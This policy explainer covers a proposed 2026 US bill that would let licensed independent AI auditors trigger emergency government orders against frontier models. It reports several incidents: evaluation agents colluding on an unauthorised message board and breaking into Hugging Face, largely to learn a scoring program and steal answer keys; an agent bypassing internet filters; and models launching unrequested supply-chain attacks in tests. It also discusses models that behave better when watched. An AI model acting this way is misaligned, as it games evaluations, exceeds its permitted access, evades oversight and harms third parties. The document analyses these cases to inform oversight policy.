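# Independent safety audits as triggers for emergency restrictions on frontier AI

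## Audits and emergency powers over frontier AI

An independent safety audit is an examination of an AI company's models and conduct by people outside the company. An emergency order is a binding, temporary government instruction to suspend or restrict something dangerous, as when an aviation authority grounds a type of aircraft after a crash. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed letting audits trigger emergency orders for the most powerful AI models. An auditor who concluded that a model presented an imminent danger would have to tell the government within days, and the government could then order the company to stop training, releasing or using the model. A bipartisan group introduced the most detailed version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, but it has not become law.

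### Models, audits and reports

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and its developer is the company that trains it. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the bill's drafters chose training computation as a stand-in. The July bill text, posted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later rounds of training towards the total. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on further training would cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage would cross it alone. Because training methods become more efficient, a model just under the threshold next year may be able to do more than one just over it today. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill describes a power for officials to raise the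 threshold but none to lower it.

Several kinds of work can provide information about a frontier model's dangers, and they are easy to confuse. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. An evaluator might give the model a copy of a vulnerable server and see whether it breaks in. The result is a measurement, and somebody still has to decide what it means for the model's release.

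An audit is broader than an evaluation. An outside body examines the developer's models, safeguards and conduct against a stated standard, and may use evaluations as part of its evidence. How demanding the audit is depends largely on that standard. The July bill contains two kinds of audit. The weaker is an annual check on whether a company complies with its own safety framework. Federal minimum requirements would limit how weak that framework could be, but a company that promised little beyond them could pass easily. For the biggest developers, the bill adds continuous assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed auditor. The IVO must judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill roughly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model materially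 contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong. The July bill would require them to report, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over the model. In a government inspection, officials investigate directly, with legal power to demand entry, documents and answers. Trahan's summary lists no such power. Federal officials would learn most of what they knew about a model from the developer's reports and the auditors' work, which is a large part of why the auditor's conclusion matters so much in this scheme.

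### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, running programs and using tools. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them that day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

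At the time, OpenAI was testing the agents in an internal evaluation that, in the company's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", which means finding and using security holes. OpenAI had not released the model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which draws on earlier reporting by Roll Call.

On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seemed to METR to be working out how the evaluation's scoring program operated, with stealing the answer keys a lesser aim. This judgement about motive is less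 certain than the counts. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and OpenAI each published a report the same day.

OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible a week after the attack ended, and the outside reports came 44 days after it ended. In between, lawmakers were already drawing conclusions. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the act's sponsors, described the event on 23 July as one of the country's most advanced AI systems breaking out of its developer's testing environment. Her description was accurate but did not indicate that hundreds of agents had coordinated with one another.

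The incident is also hard to classify because it began inside an evaluation and spread beyond it. Outsiders carried out METR's investigation, as in an audit, but it came after the harm and focused mainly on what the agents had done (how much METR could see bears on its independence as an auditor). Even whether such an event must be reported depends on how the law is worded. A competing House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order a slowdown or shutdown. It covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points). As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might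 well not have covered the event that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act seems more likely to cover such an event. Its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident, and the exception for designed evaluations appears to apply only to a model that deceives its developer.

### Five steps from audit to order

Before an audit can lead to a restriction, an auditor has to examine the model, sign a finding that it is dangerous and refer the finding to a public authority. The authority then has to make its own determination and issue an order. A failure at any step can leave a dangerous model running, and some failures can also lead to restrictions on a safe model.

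An auditor has to examine the right model at the right time. An auditor with access only to OpenAI's public products could not have examined the model that attacked Hugging Face, and one who visited once a year would have caught the problem only by chance. Relying on the company's own account would not have helped much either, since the company did not connect its model to the attack until 20 July. Tests can also mislead, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does at other times.

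An auditor's finding is a signed conclusion that a particular model presents a stated danger. The auditor can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm by reporting one that the model does not present. An auditor who wants to keep a developer's business has a reason to stay quiet, while one who expects to be blamed for a catastrophe has a reason to warn too readily. Even a correct finding is of little use if it does not identify a particular model or specify what officials would need to stop.

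Someone has to formally refer the finding to an authority that can act on it. Without a legal duty to do so, a confidentiality clause in the auditor's contract or uncertainty about whom to call might prevent the referral. The July bill would give an IVO 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The summary describes no matching duty for the annual auditors of smaller developers. Their reports would go through the ordinary process to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to the Attorney General, and an urgent warning could go unread.

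**Official determination.** The authority must now reach its own conclusion. The July bill calls the Secretary's conclusion a "written finding", which could be confused with the auditor's separate finding. Officials without enough technical staff cannot check an auditor's work, so they are likely either to approve it unchecked or to delay a decision. They may also face political pressure from a company with a product to launch or from a public that has just read about an attack.

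An emergency order can cover too little. In July, an order that barred only public release would have changed nothing, because the developer was running the model inside the company. An order can also cover too much and cut off services that people depend on, or even halt the investigation into what went wrong. And it can come too late. Partly to shorten the wait, the July bill allows the Secretary to issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before full review.

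If an IVO had been in place at OpenAI and had learned of the attack when the company did, on 20 July, its 72-hour deadline for making a referral would have fallen on 23 July. That was ten days after the attack ended, so an order could only have guarded against a repetition. If the IVO had instead noticed the agents' message board on the first day of the attack, the deadline would have fallen on 14 July, a day after the attack ended. Taking the full 72 hours would have been too slow in either case, and the auditor would have had to act well before the deadline. This assumes that the auditor would have judged the danger to be catastrophic as the bill defines it, which is far from obvious for a break-in that seems to have been aimed mainly at understanding a scoring program.

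### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the nearly 270-page Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft covered subjects from frontier models to workforce surveys and grants for open-source software. The draft already included a licensed outside auditor, the IVO, which the summary from Trahan's office lists among the defined terms. The FRONTIER Act updates the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

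| Tier in the July bill | Who falls in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual outside audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
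| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an IVO for continuous assessment |

The upper two tiers are based on money over the preceding 36 months, including that of affiliated companies. The Secretary could issue an emergency order against a developer in any tier, but only top-tier developers would have an IVO with a duty to call for one. A company with little revenue and a very capable model could therefore be subject to an order without having an auditor responsible for requesting it.

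LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the bill, three from each party. In early September, the only action it recorded after the bill's introduction was referral to two House committees. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing in August for a September committee session to amend the bill and add language on containing models.

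On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. The July version would bar states from imposing their own new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on developers, while the revision would let stricter state laws stand. The revision's full text was still unreleased at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July text was the only complete public version.

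*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The current Congress ends in early January 2027 and unpassed bills lapse with it, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

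Anyone drafting a rule of this kind, whether or not it is based on this bill, has to answer four questions, all of which the July incident complicates. The first is what danger is serious and immediate enough to count, when agents break into a real company in order to understand a test. The second is how much evidence is enough, when the outside accounts take six weeks to arrive. The third is whose finding should carry weight, when the developer holds the records and hires the auditor. The fourth is whether officials must act on a finding, and what they may stop.

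## Why an outside auditor's finding might be needed

The case for letting an auditor's finding lead to emergency restrictions rests on three premises. The first is that developers will not always restrict themselves in time. If they always did, the law could leave them alone. The second is that government cannot always detect the danger itself. If it could, officials could act without waiting for an auditor. The third is that auditors will still learn the truth when their findings can stop a product. If the threat of an order made developers hide things, purely advisory audits might protect the public better, because the auditors would know more. Most of the rival proposals in Washington are based on rejecting one of these premises, so testing the premises also helps compare the proposals.

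### Voluntary pauses

Developers held themselves back several times in 2026, OpenAI most visibly. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

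On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Within days it announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered much more than training. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

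The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer can stop itself. OpenAI acted on its own tests, before release and presumably at some commercial cost. The pauses are weaker evidence, since they came after agents had escaped, and in July OpenAI did not learn of the attack until it was over. OpenAI also set its own terms. It would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company had to agree. The precautions taken in the summer did not prevent the escape in September, which came 23 days after the delayed training run went ahead.

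Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a real argument for this change, because a developer that pauses alone falls behind, and the world may be no safer if its rivals carry on. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would let all of them continue.

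Anthropic nevertheless paused some work later in the year. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it described halting external cyber evaluations and suspending its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. That a company without a pledge paused anyway suggests that pledges are a poor predictor of behaviour. A recent, embarrassing failure may be a better one, but relying on it is not much use if the first failure is the catastrophe.

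The premise is only that developers will not *always* stop in time, and the July attack shows this for a break-in. It is harder to judge whether they would be as late to stop something that could kill people. They would have much stronger reasons to stop, but they might also find the evidence harder to interpret.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on developers to police themselves. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor who found an imminent danger could presumably warn the board committee, but the accord could not compel the company to act.

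The accord's great advantage is speed. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give officials 180 days after enactment to write licensing rules for auditors. The biggest developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the first licence. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due by 28 December 2027. Even if officials licensed an auditor that day, a developer could wait until 28 December 2028 to retain one. During those 18 months, the accord, or something like it, might be the only reason some developers had an outside auditor looking at more than compliance.

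### What officials can see for themselves

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023, under another name, to test advanced models that developers would submit voluntarily. It still evaluates some of them, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Congress has never formally authorised the centre. The June discussion draft would have done so, with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. The section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no such provision.

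That money would support a serious testing programme, but a small one by the industry's standards. The July bill counts a company as a very large developer if it spends at least $10 billion over three years. The centre's budget over the same period would be $300 million, at most 3 per cent of what one such company spends.

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, nevertheless thinks it is equipped to take on more oversight, so his successors may be more capable than the budget suggests. He told the Associated Press that the companies were notably not asking for more oversight from CAISI.

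The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-6 Astra better shows what public evaluators can find when a developer gives them access. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models but has no power to block them. Before Astra's release, it ran the model in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

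This is close to the behaviour that caused the damage at Hugging Face, and a government team found it, so a lack of skill in government cannot be the only reason to use private auditors. The institute reported the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, although it may well have told the company sooner. Simulated attacks without safeguards also overstate what customers could get the released model to do. They are better evidence about internal use, where a developer may run the model with fewer restrictions.

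Keeping skilled people is another difficulty. Stosz now works at Transluce, a private evaluation lab, and Andrew Strait, another of the Associated Press's interviewees, recently left the British institute. Two departures are weak evidence of a staffing problem, but both institutes presumably recruit from the same small pool as developers and private evaluators, who can often pay more. Strait also pointed out that no universal standards exist for testing the safety and security of AI systems, so it is hard to know whether any of these bodies is doing its job well.

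Access is probably a bigger constraint than skill. Both institutes can test a model only if its developer hands it over, and neither can routinely see what happens inside the company. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says "We rely almost entirely on what developers … choose to tell us". Its author works at Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and wants Congress to adopt it, but the article's description of the problem seems right. In September, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. The Associated Press does not report whether the agencies had already noticed.

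Reporting duties would narrow the gap. The July text would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, and large developers would normally summarise the risks of their internal use every three months. After the Hugging Face attack, the incident report would have been due on 23 July, the same day as a referral from an auditor who had learned of the attack when the company did. An auditor is therefore faster than a reporting rule only if it finds the problem before the developer does. It can also help by judging the same facts to be more serious than the developer does.

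Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would solve the access problem by giving the government access to the models. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review the most powerful models before release and again after substantial modifications. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to hand over the model along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

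Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is strong, because an evaluator may need classified information about weapons to judge how much a model would help a weapons programme. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him presenting the bill as a way to win the AI race safely, "with warning signs flashing red".

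But his review happens before release, and in July the dangerous model was running in an internal test, so its developer would not yet have had to submit it. The bill also lets a developer deploy if the government fails to finish the review in time, which protects companies from delays at an overstretched agency but lets some models through unexamined. An auditor working continuously inside the company would cover the period before release when the NSA is not yet reviewing the model.

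Supporters also claim that licensed auditors adapt better. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to judge a developer's precautions instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This is a good argument against fixed standards but a weaker one against Gottheimer's scheme, since NSA staff could update their methods too. The two schemes could also operate together, with an agency reviewing what needs secret knowledge and an auditor monitoring day-to-day activity.

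### Candour when an audit can stop a product

Suppose an engineer notices that a model sometimes alters the logs of its own tests. If the company's auditor can only advise, the company risks only a paragraph in a report by telling the auditor, and it may get some free expert help. If the auditor's finding can lead to an emergency order, the company might have to take its main product off the market after telling the auditor. Managers could avoid this without lying by running fewer alarming tests, discussing results by phone, passing documents through lawyers or answering only the exact question that the auditor asked.

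Developers have offered outside evaluators access, but it is unclear how open they would be under a trigger. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same commitment, New Jersey 101.5 reported. This is more access than a visiting auditor would normally get, but the companies volunteered it, and the reported terms include no duty to refer dangers to officials. Stosz, whose lab has tested systems from both companies, told the Associated Press that even evaluators find it "a little ambiguous" what embedding means, and questioned whether the terms of access would preserve their independence.

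When an auditor learns nothing, the July bill usually favours the developer, because a model keeps running unless the Secretary decides that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If a rule instead requires approval before release, missing evidence can delay the product, which gives the developer a reason to supply it. Gottheimer's bill has some of this effect, though its deadline limits it.

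A developer can also shop for a lenient auditor. The July bill would let a very large developer choose and pay its own IVO from among those with a licence. A firm that had made two referrals would probably find fewer new clients than one that had made none. The nonprofit Fathom, in a statement welcoming the bill, argues that competition will lead auditors to sharpen their methods (Fathom, 2026). It might, but competition for clients could just as easily reward auditors who find little.

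The bill's sponsors anticipated some of this. Under the July text, an IVO could demand access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, as far as its work reasonably required. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored confidentiality rules. (The annual auditors of large developers would have weaker rights, since a company could stop them from copying documents or restrict their note-taking.) The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its assessment report. Those reports could be six months apart, but the IVO could refer a refusal to the Attorney General at once.

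The penalty for refusing an auditor access would be up to $1 million per violation per day. One continuing violation could cost a developer more than a fifth of its revenue if it had only just crossed the bill's threshold of $5 billion over 36 months, or about $4.6 million a day. The same penalty would be less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. A company that feared an order would therefore risk much less by obstructing the auditor beforehand than by disobeying the Secretary afterwards. Congress could reduce the difference by raising the penalty for refusing access, or by letting the Secretary treat a serious refusal as evidence of danger.

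The main deterrent to lenient auditing is the threat of losing the licence. Officials would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended repairs. Catastrophes are rare, so without further checks a lenient auditor might go undetected for years. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order extra assessments to check earlier results, apparently by a different IVO if necessary.

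All these powers work best when the auditor knows what to ask for, and often only an employee can tell them. The contents page of the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. Trahan's summary of the July bill lists no equivalent. The July text would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report critical safety incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports and could ignore the rest. Employees also could not use this provision to report an incident they feared but that had not happened yet.

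Without better protection, people tend to speak up as they leave. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September in a public post that called for a pause in development. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns. A protected way to report to the IVO might have let an auditor investigate these concerns while the person raising them still had access to the evidence. Adding one seems to be the most useful single fix to the July bill, and it would take few resources.

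Even with these repairs, nobody knows how candid frontier developers would be, because none has worked under an auditor whose finding could lead to an order. They would probably be more candid if each disclosure put less at risk. Fathom wants the government to have tools for making companies close gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent. A developer that expected a modest correction might share a worrying result that it would hide if it expected a shutdown.

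### The political positions

Trump's objection comes before any of the three premises. The Associated Press reports that he has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. On the day he signed the accord, he also vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). AI has driven much of the recent growth in the US economy, and an American emergency order would not bind Chinese developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the warnings fearmongering. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks companies can choose their own pace.

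The administration does accept some testing. Trump's executive order of 2 June directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly rules out using that framework to require licences or permits for new models. Trump's opposition would still matter if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president appoints, would decide whether to act on a referral. An auditor's finding might therefore achieve very little if the president believed the danger was imaginary.

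Critics of the leading developers worry instead that the companies asking for regulation want to write it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a financial data company, told the Associated Press that the biggest companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. Stosz argues that the companies want to set the auditing criteria and choose who grades them. Kokotajlo suspects that all the talk is a way to weaken the political will for stronger measures. Anthropic replies that it has called for regulation for several years.

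Rolfes's charge does not fit the July bill very well, because a start-up would escape the bill's most expensive duty, continuous assessment. Nor does the whole industry want audits. The June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" drew objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Stosz's complaint is harder to dismiss, because officials would license the auditors and approve their methods, but each developer would still choose its own auditor.

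Outside audits have fairly broad support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, counts third-party auditing among the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates support. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey which found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. That is support for regulation in general, and many of those respondents might object to shutting down a product they use. The roadmap from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, goes further by calling for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, Lau and colleagues report.

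The coalition agrees much less on what should follow an audit. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Gottheimer, said in June that the discussion draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for third-party audits, its first support for a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But it has not endorsed the bill as a whole, so it can't be counted as a supporter of the emergency orders. In September it separately asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate could hold back a new release, but it would not provide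 the power to halt a model the company is already running internally.

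## What counts as imminent danger

A law that lets officials halt a frontier model in an emergency has to define the emergency. "Imminent danger" usually combines four judgements: the harm would be severe, it is probable enough to matter, it could come soon, and ordinary correction would come too late to prevent it. For example, an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge might judge that a collapse would kill dozens of people, that the crack makes a collapse fairly likely, that it could happen this winter, and that the next scheduled repair, in the spring, would be too late. If a repair crew could come tomorrow, the crack would be just as bad, but there would be much less need for emergency powers.

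Harm is imminent when the events leading to it have already begun, as when someone has obtained a model's help with a weapon and is buying the materials. A standing risk exists today but may never lead to harm. For example, a released model might give the same help to anyone who asked in the right way, but perhaps nobody ever will. Much of the difficulty in defining imminent danger is in deciding whether a standing risk should count.

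A standing risk can still be urgent if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of contributing to a disaster, spread evenly over the year. The chance of a disaster during a 30-day correction process is about 0.08 per cent, or 1 in 1,200. If the disaster would kill 100 people, the expected toll from waiting 30 days is 0.08 deaths, which would hardly justify shutting down a widely used product. If it would kill a million, the expected toll is about 820 deaths. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well, but the example shows why a rule based only on the time until harm would miss some dangers worth acting on.

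### Catastrophic risk in the July bill

The FRONTIER Act's emergency trigger depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

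Severity is the most exact part of this definition, though it produces some odd results. Property includes intangible property but not the value of shares, so a scandal that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not count by itself. The single-incident rule also excludes some large harms. A model that stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies over a year would cause $2 billion in losses, but a court might well treat the thefts as 10,000 separate incidents.

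The text is much vaguer about probability. It gives no number and does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so two auditors could agree that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a mass killing and still disagree about whether that was a material risk. The definition also does not mention time.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The most important exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same help. But a weapon recipe might be scattered across 40 scientific papers, and a model that assembled it into clear instructions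 would provide something more useful than any of them. A finding could depend on whether those papers count as a "substantially similar form" of the instructions.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

An IVO uses a separate test to judge a developer's precautions, or mitigation. The test weighs the probability and size of a model's anticipated benefits against those of its catastrophic risk. Counting benefits makes sense because almost any capable model carries some risk, and a rule that allowed none would prohibit models that might, for example, speed up vaccine development.

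However, the test compares only total benefits and losses, so a model can pass even if its developer could easily make it safer. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and its expected catastrophic losses are $10 billion. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would remove nine-tenths of the risk. Regulations or an auditor's approved methods might require the safeguard, but the statutory definition does not. A better test would also check whether a further precaution would cost less than the expected losses it would prevent.

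The definition does not specify whose benefits count or how to compare money with lives. If a developer's profits count fully, the definition allows a commercially successful model to pose more risk to the public than an unsuccessful one.

Both tests apply when an IVO decides whether to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce, because it must do so if the model fails the mitigation test "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary needs only to find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing an order, without weighing benefits. A model could therefore be so useful that its auditor had no duty to refer it, even though the Secretary could lawfully suspend it. This seems to be a mistake. Officials are better placed than a private auditor to decide whether a model's benefits justify a present danger of mass death, but they can only decide if someone tells them about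 the danger.

### "Present or impending"

The July bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" is much broader than "impending", because a risk is present whenever it exists. On a literal reading, a model with a weak safeguard against weapons assistance could pose an imminent catastrophic risk on the day of its release and still pose one five years later, even if nobody had ever exploited the weakness.

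Other parts of the bill support this broad reading. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent to allow it. Some imminent risks must therefore leave time for these steps. The Secretary could also renew a final order every 90 days on a new finding, so a risk could apparently remain imminent for a year or more.

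But the broad reading fits poorly with other provisions. An IVO that withdraws an earlier favourable assessment must, within seven days, file a supplemental report that assesses whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. That assessment would have little purpose if every serious weakness counted as such a threat. The bill also requires developers to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". It does not define "imminent risk" there, so a court would probably give the phrase its ordinary meaning of harm that is about to happen. Under the broad reading, "imminent" would then mean different things in different sections.

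Courts sometimes use the ordinary meaning of a defined term to limit a broad definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used a law against chemical weapons to charge a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and mailbox. The statutory definition arguably covered the chemicals, but the Supreme Court read it more narrowly, partly because nobody would ordinarily call them chemical weapons. A developer could similarly argue that nobody would call a weakness imminent if it had been in a product for five years without causing harm. The text still favours the broad reading, and a court would probably accept "present" as written while demanding strong evidence that the risk was material.

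The best argument for a broad definition is that AI systems can cause harm with little warning. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended. If officials had to wait until they could see a catastrophe coming, they would often have no time to prevent it.

The July bill also offers few milder tools. After an unfavourable assessment, a developer has 14 days to tell its IVO what it will do, and the IVO has seven days to respond. The developer must report to the Under Secretary of Commerce within 30 days of receiving the assessment. The bill does not directly require it to follow the IVO's recommendations, although regulations could. Fathom has called for tools that officials could use earlier, which suggests that it reads the trigger narrowly. On that reading, a developer that refused to fix a poorly protected model could keep running it until disaster was close.

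However, many frontier models carry some foreseeable risk of a listed kind, so on the broad reading the word "material" would be almost the only limit on the Secretary's power. An administration could use that power against a company that had fallen out with the president. Auditors might also have to refer so many models that officials could no longer tell from a referral which danger was urgent.

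The emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A broader reading of "imminent" would therefore displace other federal powers in more cases, so it would not necessarily be better for people who want a strong federal response.

Congress could keep the word "present" and add a requirement that the harm could plausibly occur before ordinary correction takes effect. The July text requires an order to describe any known fix, but the Secretary can act whether or not one is available. The extra condition would let officials act on a danger without knowing when the harm would occur, while leaving slower problems to normal oversight. Developers would promise quick fixes, so officials would need to judge whether to believe them.

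### Lessons from hazardous waste

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, the Environmental Protection Agency can sue or issue orders when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". Private parties can sue on the same ground.

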